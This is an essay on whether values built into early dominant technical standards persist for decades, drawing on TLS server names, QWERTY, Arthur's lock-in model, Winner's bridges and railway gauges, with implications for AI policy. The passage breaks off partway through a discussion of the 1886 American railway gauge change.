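# Do the values built into early dominant technical standards persist for decades, and what follows for AI?

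## Standards, the values in them, and what it means for a value to persist

A technical standard is a shared specification that lets separately made products or networks work together. Most of the choices in a standard are mundane, such as the width of a plug or the order of the fields in a message, but some affect how companies and governments can treat people: who can see what they do, who can cut them off, and whose permission they need. Engineers made many such choices for the telephone network and the internet decades ago. The history of those choices is evidence on whether the values in early dominant artificial intelligence systems will stay in place long afterwards.

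One example is the name of the website a person visits. Browsers open secure connections using Transport Layer Security (TLS), a protocol (a standard for how machines exchange messages) that encrypts the pages. The 1999 version of TLS gave the browser no way to tell the server which site it wanted, which was awkward for companies that ran many sites from one network address. Blake-Wilson, Nystrom and colleagues (2003), in *Transport Layer Security (TLS) Extensions*, fixed this by letting the browser put the site's name in its opening message, which is sent before encryption begins. They recommended that browsers and other client programs do so whenever they look up a server by name. An internet provider, employer or censor between the browser and the server could then read which site a person was visiting, though not the pages. In their security review of the feature, the engineers discussed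 buffer overflows and look-alike names but not observers on the network, and they wrote that the field otherwise "does not appear to introduce significant security issues".

The same standards body published a remedy in March 2026, almost 23 years later. In *TLS Encrypted Client Hello*, Rescorla, Oku and colleagues call the readable name "perhaps the most sensitive information left unencrypted" in the current version of TLS. In their design, the browser encrypts its real opening message and wraps it in an outer one that names only the company serving the site. An observer can see that somebody is connecting to a large hosting provider, but not which of its sites they want. Very few web users ever knew of either choice.

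### What counts as a standard, and who makes them

Formally, a standard is a document "established by consensus and approved by a recognized body" that provides rules, guidelines or characteristics for common and repeated use. This is the internationally agreed wording, as given by HZN, Croatia's national standards body. In everyday use, the word also covers many things that did not begin that way, such as the QWERTY keyboard and Microsoft's Windows, which became standards because enough typists, buyers and programmers settled on them. Economists treat these market standards in much the same way as formal ones.

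Standards can also be open or proprietary. The Internet Society's *Open Internet Standards* (2025) defines open standards as publicly available specifications developed through a transparent process with broad participation, and proprietary standards as those whose private owners control development, distribution and access. Even an open standard that a committee has fully approved has no effect until somebody builds it into a product. Adoption is voluntary, and the market decides which standards succeed, though law can influence the outcome. *Policy strategies for value-based technology standards* (Andersdotter and Olejnik, 2021) explains that the European Commission can request a "harmonised" standard, and that regulators then presume that a product which meets it complies with the relevant European law.

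Five bodies matter most for telephone networks and the internet:

- The International Telecommunication Union (ITU) is a treaty body of states that has coordinated telegraph and telephone networks since 1865. Companies can join its technical work.
- The European Telecommunications Standards Institute (ETSI) mixes governments and businesses, and is one of the bodies that write Europe's harmonised standards.
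- 3GPP is a partnership of regional standards bodies, ETSI among them, that writes the specifications for mobile networks from the third generation onwards.
- The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) writes the internet's core protocols, TLS included, and publishes them in a numbered series of documents called RFCs. Anyone can take part.
- The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) writes standards for the web, among them versions of HTML, the language of web pages, and guidelines on making sites accessible to disabled people.

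Andersdotter and Olejnik classify ETSI as a formal body and the IETF and W3C as industry-driven. The distinction is blurry because the IETF also requires consensus, public review and a steering group's approval before it publishes a standard. Timing may be a more useful distinction. Europe's formal system developed to reconcile existing national standards, such as those for steel pipes or electric plugs, so its committees could draw on years of use. In information technology, the invention and the standard often arrive together, and some industry groups now write shared code instead of a specification. People making early choices in these fields have little experience of the consequences to guide them, as the 2003 review of the server name shows.

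The World Bank's *International Standards Proliferate, Reshaping Global Economy* (2025) reports that the benefits of standards go disproportionately to the wealthy countries and large multinational companies that set them, while many developing countries take little part in the process.

### Why users stay with a standard

Network effects and switching costs keep people using a standard once it is popular. A network effect is the gain each user gets from others using the same thing. *Network Effects and Switching Costs* (Klemperer, 2005) gives the telephone as an example of a direct network effect, because it is worth more to each subscriber as more people join, and the computer as an example of an indirect one, because a popular computer attracts more software. A switching cost is what a user must spend or lose to move to an alternative, such as the hours it takes to learn a new program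 or the paperwork of closing one bank account and opening another.

Suppose a new standard is better than the old one by an amount *q* for every user, that moving costs each user *s*, and that each user gains *b* from every one of the *n* other people on the same standard. Somebody who moves alone gains *q* but loses *s* + *bn*, so moving alone is worthwhile only if *q* is greater than *s* + *bn*. If everybody moves at once, nobody loses *bn*, so moving is worthwhile if *q* is greater than *s*. With *q* = 5, *s* = 2 and *bn* = 10, a lone mover ends up 7 worse off, while a joint move would leave each person 3 better off. Between the two thresholds, users stay with a standard that they would all be better off leaving together. Real users differ in what they want, and a rival can pay the first movers to switch, so the range is usually less clear-cut than this.

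Early users have a disproportionate influence on which standard reaches that position. People join the network they expect to win, and that expectation helps it win. Klemperer uses the term "excess early power" to describe how early users' preferences count for more than those of later users. The economist Brian Arthur's model of competing technologies is the classic account of how small early events can settle the outcome. Klemperer adds that the outcome often favours a technology with a single owner over an open one, because the owner has a reason to sell cheaply at the start and recover the money later. Other economists dispute how often this process leaves the world with a bad standard.

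If the new standard is compatible with the old one, a user who switches alone keeps most of *bn*. Blake-Wilson and colleagues designed their extension so that old and new software could work together, so it needed no coordinated switch. The encrypted version also lets a browser connect to servers that don't support it. Its adoption is probably slowed by the other term, *s*, which falls on the hosting company because it has to do the work, while the visitor gets most of the privacy.

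### Four things that can persist

An embedded value is a preference about how people should be treated, or who should hold control, that a design makes easier to realise than rival designs would. Nobody needs to have intended the result. The engineers of 2003 wanted to help companies host several sites on one machine, but their design made it easier to watch and block web users than an encrypted name would have, and in that sense it favoured the observer. Andersdotter and Olejnik make the general point that technology standards are not neutral with respect to values, because the choice of features affects which business models will work and what others can build on top.

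"The value persisted" can mean at least four things, and they come apart in practice.

The design is the specification and the machinery built to it. TLS still includes the readable name, and encrypting that name is an optional addition.

The default is what a system does when nobody changes its settings. Defaults have shifted toward encryption. Hajda, Oezdil and colleagues, in *The Fragile Privacy of Encrypted Client Hello*, report that Chrome and Firefox support the encrypted message by default, while Apple's Safari leaves it off. Cloudflare, which delivers traffic for many websites, turned it on for its free customers in 2024.

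The outcome is what happens to people, in this case whether their connections are protected. Hajda and colleagues used Firefox data to count connections between April and September 2025, before the standard was final but after the browsers had adopted it. A Firefox browser that has no key for a site sends a dummy in place of the encrypted message. More than 60 billion connections a day carried the dummy and roughly 180 million, or about 0.3 per cent, carried a real encrypted message. Yet about one Firefox user in five made at least one protected connection each day. Both figures are correct, and either could be used to support a claim about whether exposure "persists". The protection also depends almost entirely on Cloudflare, which served 99.99 per cent of the 1.1 million domains that offered it in early 2025. That makes it easy to block, and Russia does so by filtering the outer name that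 Cloudflare's sites share.

The governance norm is a standing rule or habit of the body that makes the standard, such as who may take part and what the body refuses to standardise. The IETF still works by consensus, as it did in 2003. Since 2020 its written policy has also been to favour end users when their interests conflict with those of others, and the W3C similarly puts users first in its order of priority for HTML. The IETF's policy came 17 years after the readable server name. A norm can therefore outlast a design, or be adopted long after it and conflict with it.

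Norms that favor a value do not guarantee that a standard protecting it will succeed. The W3C hosted work on Do Not Track, a browser setting that asked websites not to follow the user around the web, and European law encouraged such protections. According to Andersdotter and Olejnik, Europe's data protection authorities took no part in writing the standard, companies could not tell whether following it would satisfy the law, and the effort failed.

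### Three tests for a claim of persistence

Long survival is easy to over-read, and three questions help to discipline it.

We have to ask separately whether the choice is still in force in the design, the default, the outcome and the norm, because a clause can remain in a specification for decades after everyone has stopped relying on it.

If nobody has tried to change a choice, it may be firmly fixed or merely ignored, and you can't tell which from its age. It therefore matters whether the choice has met serious pressure, such as a rival product, a law, a scandal or an organised campaign with the means to win. The first draft proposal to encrypt the server name field dates from September 2018, so the field's first fifteen years are probably weaker evidence of its staying power than the years since.

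An early standard caused a later result only if some other plausible starting point would have led to a different one. Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), an essay about effects over much longer timescales, sets a similar condition, that the effect could easily have failed to occur had history gone differently. This condition is the hardest of the three to check, because history runs only once. Countries that adopted different standards are the nearest thing to a control group.

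An invented case shows how the tests apply. Suppose that in 1995 the makers of hotel door locks agree on a standard under which each lock keeps a 90-day record of every card that opens it. In 2025 nine in ten hotel locks still follow the standard, and a critic concludes that the hotel trade of the 1990s fixed the surveillance of guests for a generation. The specification still contains the log, so the design has lasted thirty years. But in 2018 a court fined a hotel chain over its records, and within a year the makers were shipping locks that erased them after a day. The 90-day default had gone unchallenged for 23 years, and the makers abandoned it after the first serious challenge. Meanwhile, a neighbouring country had started with a rival standard that kept no log, but insurers there demanded one, and by 2005 its locks also kept records for 90 days. The critic is right that the design lasted,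 but wrong that it fixed the surveillance of guests, since the makers cut the records to a day once challenged, and the neighbouring country adopted the same 90-day records without starting from the same standard.

### Two meanings of lock-in

Economists and philosophers both talk about lock-in, and they mean different things by it.

For economists, lock-in is the situation in the algebra above, where users stay with a standard because switching alone costs more than it brings. Farrell and Klemperer (2007), in *Coordination and Lock-In*, write of network effects and switching costs "locking customers or even markets in to early choices". Users may stay even if they strongly dislike the standard, but a good enough rival, a converter or a government order can end the lock-in.

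The other sense comes from longtermism, the view that the effects of present actions on the very distant future matter a great deal morally. Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman give the usual definition in Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023). A feature of the world is locked in at a particular time if there was notable uncertainty before then about how it would turn out in the long run, and much less afterwards. Global value lock-in applies this to values. Before lock-in, powerful actors might end up adopting any of many different values. After it, they all hold values from a much smaller set and are very unlikely to adopt any from outside it. *AGI and Lock-in* reserves the term for cases that last at least millions of years.

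This definition does not depend on the cost of change or on anyone's ability to make it. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman set aside an older definition, under which key aspects of the future become almost impossible to alter, because it is often unclear whose options should count. If a ruler could rewrite the constitution tomorrow but predictably will never want to, that counts as value lock-in. Society can also keep changing, as long as the range of places where it might end up has narrowed. The definition has no sharp cutoff, since "notable" uncertainty and "much smaller" are matters of degree.

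Either kind of lock-in can occur without the other. Millions of people who type on QWERTY keyboards disagree about religion and politics, so a standard can dominate a market without determining its users' values. Rulers who all want the same thing may also face no switching costs. The timescales differ greatly too. The ITU, the oldest of the standards bodies above, dates only from 1865, so its history cannot show directly that a value will last a million years. A dominant standard contributes to value lock-in only if it narrows the values that powerful actors may later hold. Keyboards and plugs do not do that. Whether AI systems built to enforce a fixed set of rules could do so is a separate question that does not depend on switching costs.

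## The case that early standards fix values for decades

The case that early standards fix values combines two claims. Economists supply most of the evidence that early choices become hard to undo, even after the reasons for them have gone. Political theorists and lawyers supply most of the evidence that such choices carry values, because they help some people and hold others back. If both claims are true of the same standard, people can live for decades under values they had no say in. Few writers have tried to show both for a single standard, so the case depends heavily on how well the two bodies of evidence can be combined.

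### How typists kept QWERTY in place

The typewriter keyboard is the standard example of an early choice that stuck. The economic historian David (1985) describes its origins in *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY*. In 1867 Christopher Latham Sholes, a Milwaukee printer, applied for a patent on a machine whose typebars struck the paper from underneath, out of the typist's sight. When a bar jammed, the machine kept printing the same letter until the typist lifted the carriage and noticed. Sholes spent the next six years rearranging the keys to reduce the jams. Remington, the arms maker, took over manufacture in 1873, and its mechanics finished the layout. They moved the R to the top row, which let salesmen type TYPE WRITER using only that row.

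QWERTY had only a small lead at first. David estimates that the United States had little more than 5,000 QWERTY machines at the start of the 1880s. Rival makers had already found mechanisms that avoided jams, and some sold a keyboard called the "Ideal", whose home row held ten letters that can spell over 70 per cent of English words. Yet by the mid-1890s the industry was moving to QWERTY, and over the next decade the main makers of machines without typebars began to offer it too.

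David's explanation is touch typing, which arrived in the late 1880s and which its inventors had adapted to Remington's keyboard. It gave the typewriter business three features that together locked the layout in:

- **Technical interrelatedness.** A typist's memory of the keys had to match the machine. An office got more from a typewriter that trained typists could use, and typists got more from training that suited the machines in offices.
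- **Economies of scale.** Every QWERTY machine sold made QWERTY training a safer choice for the next student, and every student made the machine a better purchase for the next office.
- **Quasi-irreversible investment.** Makers could rearrange the keys cheaply, but typists could not cheaply relearn them, so the makers gave way.

Employers had little reason to pay for retraining, since a typist could take the new skill to another firm. David points out that the wartime US Navy did try retraining typists, using the layout that August Dvorak and W. L. Dealey had patented in 1932, and that in its experiments the gain in speed repaid the cost within ten days of full-time work. Economists have since challenged the evidence that Dvorak's layout was better. If the two layouts are about equally good, few typists ever had a reason to leave QWERTY, and its survival is little evidence of how hard leaving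 would have been. David himself wrote that the story was only an illustration and did not establish how much of the world works this way.

The economic history article *Path Dependence* applies David's three conditions to a second example, railway track gauge (the distance between the rails). New lines nearly always used the gauge of the lines they joined, even when their engineers preferred another, and a railway rarely changed its gauge unless its neighbours did too.

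### Arthur's model of two technologies

In *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events*, Brian Arthur (1983) showed how a market could get stuck in this way even if every user chose sensibly. He imagined two new technologies, A and B, and two kinds of user who arrive one at a time and each pick one. R-users naturally prefer A and S-users prefer B, but both also gain from every earlier adopter of the technology they pick.

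| | Value of choosing A | Value of choosing B |
|---|---|---|
| R-user | a_R + r·n_A | b_R + r·n_B |
| S-user | a_S + s·n_A | b_S + s·n_B |

Here n_A and n_B are the numbers of earlier adopters of A and B. The a and b terms are what a user would get from each technology if nobody else had it, and r and s are what R-users and S-users gain from each additional earlier adopter. An R-user chooses B over A when b_R + r·n_B is greater than a_R + r·n_A, which happens once B leads by more than (a_R − b_R)/r adopters. Likewise, an S-user chooses A over B once A leads by more than (b_S − a_S)/s adopters.

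In *Competing Technologies*, Leydesdorff and Van den Besselaar (2010) ran the model with users who got 0.8 from their preferred technology or 0.2 from the other, plus 0.01 for each earlier adopter of the technology they chose. The gap of 0.6 between the two technologies puts the barrier at a lead of 0.6/0.01 = 60 adopters. Until one technology reaches it, R-users take A and S-users take B, and because the two kinds of user arrive at random, the lead goes up or down by one with equal probability. Once A is more than 60 ahead, S-users choose A as well, and the lead can only grow.

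A fair random walk that starts midway between two barriers, each *L* steps away, takes *L*² steps on average to reach one of them. With barriers 60 steps away, the market locks in after about 3,600 adopters on average. Halving r and s to 0.005 doubles the distance to 120 and quadruples the average to about 14,400. By the same theory, about 4 per cent of markets would still be open after 10,000 adopters in the first case, and more than half in the second. This fits the simulations, in which markets of 10,000 adopters often failed to lock in at the lower values of r and s.

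The model also shows why early events matter so much. When A is ahead by *x* units, its chance of winning is (60 + *x*)/120. Suppose a government department happens to buy thirty units of A before anyone else has chosen. A's chance of taking the whole market rises from 50 to 75 per cent. The same purchase made when B is already 200 units ahead has no effect on A's chance.

A losing technology may not recover even if it becomes the better product. In a simulation, Leydesdorff and Van den Besselaar waited until technology A had two-thirds of a market of more than 2,000 users, then multiplied every user's natural preference for technology B by ten and cut their preference for A to a tenth. None of the lock-ins broke, and it took a further tenfold change to force a reversal. Arthur (1989), in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events*, concluded that ordinary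 taxes and subsidies would not easily shift such a market. Each new adopter widens the gap between the technologies, so a subsidy that would have been large enough last year may be too small now.

These results rest on strong assumptions. Arthur assumes an endless supply of users, split evenly between two types, who choose once and never switch. They know exactly how many people have adopted each technology but don't consider which will win. Each new adopter adds the same amount of value, however many there are already. Nobody owns either technology, so no company can cut its price to catch up.

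Arthur thought that users who try to guess the winner would probably make lock-in more likely. But if the benefits of a larger network eventually level off, both technologies can survive. Leydesdorff and Van den Besselaar found that lock-in nearly vanished in nine runs out of ten when users ignored any lead smaller than 5 per cent of the market. A lead of 60 adopters is 12 per cent of the first 500 but only 0.6 per cent of 10,000, so users who would notice it early would ignore it later.

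The model also measures time only by counting adopters, and 3,600 of them might arrive in an afternoon or over thirty years. The evidence that influence lasts for decades therefore has to come from history. In the model, a locked-in market stays that way forever unless somebody changes the numbers from outside. Dolfsma and Leydesdorff (2009) argue in *Lock-in & Break-out from Technological Trajectories* that political decisions can be one such outside influence, upsetting an arrangement that markets and technology have jointly settled.

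### How a design can carry a value

Arthur's model works the same whether or not A and B treat people differently. The political theorist Langdon Winner supplied that part of the argument in *Do Artifacts Have Politics?* (1980). He argues that a design can settle arrangements of power and authority among people, which he calls "politics," before anyone uses the technology.

Owners sometimes intend a technology's social effects. In the mid-1880s Cyrus McCormick II spent about $500,000 on moulding machines for his reaper factory in Chicago. They made worse castings than his skilled workers had, at a higher cost, but unskilled men could run them, so McCormick could replace the skilled workers, who had organised a union. He abandoned the machines after three years, by which time the union was gone. The loss of the union outlasted the machines, so counting how long a technology stays in use can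 understate its influence.

More often, nobody intends the effect. Researchers at the University of California developed a mechanical tomato harvester that cost more than $50,000 and made sense only on very large farms. The number of tomato growers in California fell from about 4,000 in the early 1960s to about 600 in 1973. Winner knew of nobody who thought this was a plot. The server name left readable in 2003 is a similar case.

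Winner also argues that people have the most freedom of choice the first time they introduce a technology, and that once they have committed themselves, "the original flexibility vanishes for all practical purposes". In his account, equipment, investment and habit hold the choice in place, much as a founding law does. Winner asserts this without measuring it, and one of his own examples counts against it. Buses, buildings and pavements had long shut disabled people out of public life, mostly through neglect, but designers began rebuilding them after disabled Americans organised in the 1970s.

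Langdon Winner also argues, more strongly, that a few technologies require a particular form of authority. The atom bomb, for example, needs a strict chain of command under any government. Other technologies are only more compatible with one arrangement than another, as supporters of solar power say of solar panels and local control. Communication standards mostly seem to fall into this second group. A network with one central exchange makes it easy to listen in on callers, but doesn't require anyone to do so.

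### The dispute over the Long Island bridges

Winner's most famous example is his weakest. Robert Moses, who built many of New York's roads and parks between the 1920s and the 1970s, put about two hundred low bridges over the parkways of Long Island, some with only nine feet of clearance at the kerb. Winner, following Robert Caro's 1974 biography of Moses, wrote that Moses chose the height to block buses, which were twelve feet tall, and so keep poor and Black New Yorkers from riding them to his park at Jones Beach.

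Joerges (1999), in *Do Politics have Artefacts?*, found little support for the story. Caro's evidence for the motive came from two conversations decades after the event, one with an engineer who had worked for Moses and one with a regional planner. American parkways already banned buses and other commercial vehicles, so Moses could hardly have admitted them even if he had wanted to. Raising the bridges would have been expensive, and people could reach the beaches by other roads. Joerges also quotes a 1951 report in which Moses blamed an 80-cent fare for sending low-income families to Coney Island instead.

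Later evidence hasn't settled the matter. Planetizen's *Robert Moses, Robert Caro Back in the News* reports that the planning historian Thomas Campanella compared twenty bridges on Moses's Southern State Parkway with twenty on other parkways of the period and found Moses's substantially lower. Kenneth Jackson, a historian of New York, attributes their height to cost. City Journal reports that a bus company published a schedule of daily services to Jones Beach in 1937, and that Black residents made up less than 5 per cent of the city in 1930. A barrier to buses at that time would have kept out mainly working-class white people.

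Joerges weakens the example considerably, but the general argument less. He accepts that Winner has plausible cases of milder influence, and the cases of the harvester and the inaccessible buildings do not depend on anyone's motives. He also suggests that almost any attempt to control people through building would fail in the same way, but admits in a footnote that examples are "peculiarly difficult" to give.

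The bridges do show how a design and a rule can work together. The ban already kept buses off the parkways, so the bridges would have mattered only if somebody had lifted it. But officials can repeal a ban in a day, while rebuilding two hundred bridges takes years. NYC Urbanism's *Robert Moses' Low Parkway Bridges* mentions a bus full of high-school students that crashed into one of them within the last decade or so. The design has lasted some ninety years, whatever value Moses meant it to serve, though fares and car ownership probably had more effect than the bridges on who went to Jones Beach.

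### Software and protocols as rules

Lawyers took up the same idea when the internet became popular. In *Lawrence Lessig on the increasing regulation of cyberspace*, the American law professor Lessig (2000) argued that every age has its own threat to liberty. The framers of the US Constitution feared the federal government, John Stuart Mill feared social pressure, and twentieth-century reformers feared the market. Lessig thought the regulator online was code, meaning the software and hardware that determine what people can do there. In his view, Americans failed to notice this regulation because they were so used to thinking of liberty as freedom from government.

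Code and law enforce rules differently. A law against reading a file threatens a penalty afterwards, so a person can still read the file and argue the case in court. If the software refuses to open the file, the person can't read it and often has nobody to appeal to. Lessig (1998) began *The Laws of Cyberspace* with the internal passports of tsarist Russia, which recorded a person's estate and determined where they could go and whom they could associate with. A login system that checks identity at every step can sort people in a similar way without officials.

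*The Code Is the Law* (Lessig, 1999) supports the claim that code carries values better than the claim that early code keeps them in place. Lessig assumed that "West Coast Code", the software industry's counterpart to the laws of Congress, already regulated people, but he treated how it would regulate them as an open question. He wanted companies to publish their code, or at least its rules, so that people could choose, which makes sense only if the way code regulates people can still change.

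Laura DeNardis extended the argument from software in general to the standards underneath it. The main thesis of her 2009 book *Protocol Politics* is that protocols are political as well as technical, according to *Celebrating 10 years of Protocol Politics* (2019) from the Internet Governance Lab, where DeNardis was faculty director. She worked from IETF records and first-hand accounts, and her main case is IPv6, the addressing system that engineers designed because IPv4 was running out of addresses. When addresses are scarce, whoever hands them out has power over who can join the network. The choice of a successor to IPv4 also involved civil liberties, American military aims and rivalry between institutions.

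The domain name system, which translates names such as example.org into the numbers that computers use, comes closest to being a single case for both claims. *The problem of future users* (Malcic, 2016) traces it to ARPANET, the American research network that preceded the internet. ARPANET numbered its sites in order of installation, so the University of California, Los Angeles, the first site, was number 1. The engineers disliked the numbers and the improvised names that went with them. In 1971 one of the engineers, Robert Braden, pleaded, "let's not perpetrate systems programmers' midnight decisions on all future Network users!"

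They did replace that scheme while it was still easy to do so. As late as 1982, the internet had no more than 25 active networks and a few hundred computers. The new system arranged names in a hierarchy, and two of its designers defined a domain as "a region of jurisdiction for name assignment", which meant that somebody had authority over each branch. ICANN, the organisation that has coordinated the system since 1998, inherited that hierarchy. Malcic argues that values can reinforce an early choice, as typists' existing skills did, because engineers who have come to see a hierarchy as natural make the next institution hierarchical too.

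This mechanism is plausible, and it explains why a naming scheme might shape an organisation founded fifteen years later. But Malcic's evidence is archival, and there is no internet with flat names to compare with ours. A global naming system might have ended up with a central coordinator anyway, since somebody has to stop two people from claiming the same name.

### The telephone as a precedent for AI

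The same reasoning now appears in arguments about AI policy. Brookings' *Happy anniversary, Alexander Graham Bell. What have we learned in 150 years?* (2026) compares AI with the telephone and the internet, and warns that the outcome of today's architectural decisions "will echo for decades". Those decisions concern interoperability, openness and access across chips, cloud computing, models, developer tools and distribution, most of which a handful of companies increasingly control.

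The telephone is the encouraging case in the comparison. Each area had one network because duplicate wires made little sense, but in exchange the operators had to carry everyone's traffic on equal terms. Researchers could therefore use the existing phone lines when they began linking computers in the late 1960s. A 1956 antitrust settlement had also opened AT&T's patents to others, and IBM began selling software separately from its machines in 1969. Brookings concludes that decisions like these made the early internet open, and that governments that leave AI alone in the hope of repeating the internet's success have misread the history.

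Its evidence only partly supports the case for lasting influence. The telephone network's equal-access rules did help a later technology that nobody had foreseen. But those rules were legal obligations on the owners of the wires, and a different government could have built the same network without them. The 1956 settlement also came eighty years after Bell's first call, so it was hardly an early choice. And the internet's openness did not carry over to the services built on it. A few companies came to dominate search, social media, mobile operating systems and digital advertising, even though the network still carried everybody's traffic.

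A defender of the view could fairly reply that eighty years is a long time to wait for AT&T's patents. That delay is probably the best reason to act early on AI, even if nothing about the first standards is permanent.

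## The case that lock-in is weaker than it looks

Since 1990 the economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis have argued that markets rarely stay with a bad standard when a better one is worth the cost of switching. They think the famous examples of lock-in are wrong on the facts, and that models such as Arthur's leave out what people do to escape it. They write about inferior products rather than values, but if users can leave a standard more easily than Arthur's model suggests, they can also leave behind the values built into it.

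### The evidence on QWERTY

Liebowitz and Margolis (1990), in *The Fable of the Keys*, re-examined the typing experiments and found almost no evidence that QWERTY was worse than Dvorak's layout. The strongest evidence for Dvorak was the US Navy's wartime study. The Navy selected fourteen typists, according to MIT's *The Dvorak Keyboard*, and Interesting Thing of the Day's *The Dvorak keyboard layout* reports speed gains of as much as 75 per cent. Liebowitz and Margolis objected that the Navy had measured its two groups differently. It compared the Dvorak typists' first and last days, but compared averages of the QWERTY typists' first four and last four days, which made the QWERTY typists' improvement look smaller.

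A second government study, from 1956, contradicted the first. According to the reference article *Dvorak keyboard layout*, Earle Strong retrained typists on Dvorak for the General Services Administration, and they needed 100 hours to regain their old speed. He then trained them further alongside QWERTY typists of equal ability and found no advantage for Dvorak. Dvorak's supporters consider that study biased too. Three ergonomic studies that Liebowitz and Margolis cite put Dvorak ahead by 2.3, 5 and 6.2 per cent.

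A typist who loses 100 hours to retraining on Dvorak and then types 5 per cent faster needs about 2,000 hours, or roughly a year of full-time typing, to make up the loss. David had repeated a Navy claim that it would take ten days. Dvorak may well be slightly better, but probably not by enough to make retraining worthwhile for most typists.

Galbraith and Kay (2025) argue in *QWERTY the search for optimality and IP complementarity* that QWERTY, the standard example of a historical accident, was actually an efficient design from the start. Even if they are right, a layout that suited the machines of the 1870s may not suit a laptop.

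### When path dependence is a market failure

Liebowitz and Margolis, in *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History*, a 1995 paper, divide path dependence into three degrees.

First-degree path dependence is a lasting choice that does no harm. The emergency number is 999 in Britain and 911 in the United States. Changing either number would be expensive and confusing, but neither country would gain by adopting the other's.

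Second-degree path dependence is a lasting choice that people regret but could not have known was wrong at the time. The engineers who specified IPv4 in 1981 allowed about 4.3 billion addresses, which was ample for a research network. If they could not have foreseen billions of phones online, the shortage that followed is an example of second-degree path dependence.

Third-degree path dependence is an avoidable error in which users end up with a worse option even though somebody knew, or could have known, of a better one that was feasible and worth its cost. Text messages between iPhones and Android phones are a possible case. The Third Bit's *Setting the Standard* describes how Apple kept these messages on the old SMS standard for years after Android phones adopted its successor, RCS, which handles group chats and high-resolution pictures. Apple executives acknowledged in internal documents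 that RCS would make it easier to leave the iPhone. Apple added RCS in 2024, so it was evidently feasible. A critic would still have to show that users lost more from the delay than Apple gained.

Liebowitz and Margolis count only avoidable errors as market failures. In their view, adopting a worse standard is not a failure if nobody knew it was worse, and neither is keeping it if switching would cost more than it gained. They include the cost of getting everyone to agree, so if organising a switch would be too expensive, they conclude that there was no feasible alternative and therefore no market failure.

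That test is reasonable for deciding whether a government should step in, but it doesn't measure whether early choices last. IPv4's short addresses have been in use for more than forty years, whether or not anyone was at fault.

### Who pays the first movers

Arthur illustrated lock-in with a table of payoffs for two technologies. In his example, the first adopter gets 10 from technology A and 4 from technology B, and everyone picks A, even though B would be the better choice once more than thirty people had adopted it. Liebowitz and Margolis replied that people who knew these figures and expected a large market would all pick B.

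Arthur told them in correspondence that he meant each adopter's payoff to depend on how many people had adopted earlier, so an early adopter of B would never receive the higher payoffs that later adopters get. They answered that everyone would then rather wait than go first, and no technology would get started unless somebody paid the early adopters. A technology's owner can make such payments and recover the money later, and the owner of the better technology can afford to pay more.

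Take the earlier example of a new standard that is better by 5 and costs 2 to join, and suppose it has eleven potential users, who each gain 1 from every other person on the same standard. The first person to switch still loses 7, the second 5, the third 3 and the fourth 1, but the fifth gains 1 and so will switch without being paid. If an owner of the new standard pays the first four a total of 16 to cover their losses, the rest will follow, and the switch will leave each of the eleven 3 better off, or 33 in total.

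Video recorders are the best historical example of owners competing in this way. Sony began selling Betamax in April 1975, and its rival VHS reached American shops only in the summer of 1977. The two camps matched each other's prices and signed up other manufacturers, but VHS tapes recorded for longer. Despite Betamax's two-year lead, VHS was outselling it within months, and by 1984 every manufacturer except Sony had adopted VHS. But most households had yet to buy a recorder in 1977, so VHS could win by attracting new customers without persuading many people to throw a machine away.

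Nobody owns open standards like TLS or the internet's addressing system, so the money for early movers has to come from a government or from a company that profits in some other way.

### Markets in the laboratory

Economists have also tested lock-in in small artificial markets, where they can decide which product is better. In *The Quest for QWERTY*, Hossain and Morgan (2009) divided 80 participants into groups of four, in effect two buyers and two sellers choosing where to trade. Each market ran for 15 periods. Only one platform, usually the worse one, was open for the first five. Then a rival opened, and players could choose between the two in every remaining period.

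In one version of the experiment, each player earned 9 points a period if all four used the better platform and 7 if all four used the worse one. A player who moved to the better platform alone earned only 1, so in theory a group could have stayed on the worse one until the end. In 60 markets, no group got stuck on the worse platform. Hossain's university at the time reports that even when the better platform charged a higher fee, it had 90 per cent of the market after four periods (HKUST 2010).

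Heggedal and Helland (2014), in *Platform Selection in the Lab*, reproduced this result with Norwegian students and then raised a single payoff from 13 points to 24, before fees. A player earned this payoff by being on the worse platform with both trading partners and no competitor. Nobody could earn it while all four players were on the same platform, so under standard theory the change should have made no difference. Yet the better platform's share stayed below 30 per cent for the last ten periods.

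The players did not settle on the worse platform either. With the changed payoffs, 27 per cent of them switched platforms from one period to the next in the final round of markets, so they were failing to agree rather than locked in. But a head start for the worse platform did lower a player's chance of choosing the better one by 11 percentage points.

The main weakness of these experiments is probably that the players had no skills to relearn or equipment to scrap, so the experiments test network effects almost without switching costs. The players could also see from the payoffs which platform was better. Using students as players probably matters less, because they earned about the hourly wage of a research assistant, and companies choosing a standard have more money at stake and more reason to think ahead.

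Moving first also required little sacrifice. In the version above, a player who moved alone gave up 6 points for one period and, if the others followed at once, gained 2 in each of the remaining nine. The move was also easy to notice in a group of four, as it would not be among a hundred million people. The related experiment in Kellogg Insight's *Why Markets Tip to One Platform (or Not)* (2012) used markets of no more than eight players. When *Should I Stay or Should I Go?* (Heggedal, Helland and Neset Joslin, 2016) made choices irreversible, players were more reluctant to lead than theory predicts. Even Marginal Revolution's blog post *Do people get stuck on QWERTY?* (2009), which argued that the lock-in theory should probably be abandoned, made an exception for languages because switching between them is so hard.

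### Converters and double running

Some users can leave a standard without waiting for the others. A converter lets people on a new standard exchange traffic with people on the old one. In the example of eleven users, moving alone is worthwhile if the converter preserves more than 70 per cent of the benefit of sharing a standard with the other ten. Running both systems preserves all of that benefit, and is worthwhile if maintaining the old one costs less than 3.

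Nineteenth-century railways used two methods where tracks of different gauges met. Some lifted each car with a steam hoist and swapped its wheels, handling eight to ten cars an hour, according to Linda Hall Library's *The Transcontinental Railroad*. Others laid a third rail so that trains of two gauges could share a line. These methods can also prolong an old standard by making it easier to keep using.

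Governments can reduce switching costs directly. Number portability rules let telephone customers keep their numbers when they changed carriers. According to The Third Bit, this removed one of the strongest reasons to stay.

### The gauge change of 1886

By the early 1880s most American railways had settled on rails 4 feet 8.5 inches apart, but nearly 70 per cent of southern track had a gauge of 5 feet. Cars could be hoisted and refitted with wheels for the other gauge, but Gross (2019) explains in *Collusive Investments in Technological Compatibility* that the refitted cars damaged the track, had to run slowly and could tip over on curves. Still, a railway deep in the South would have lost by converting alone, because it would have cut itself off from its neighbours. A railway at the edge of the region would only have moved the break in gauge to the other end of its line.

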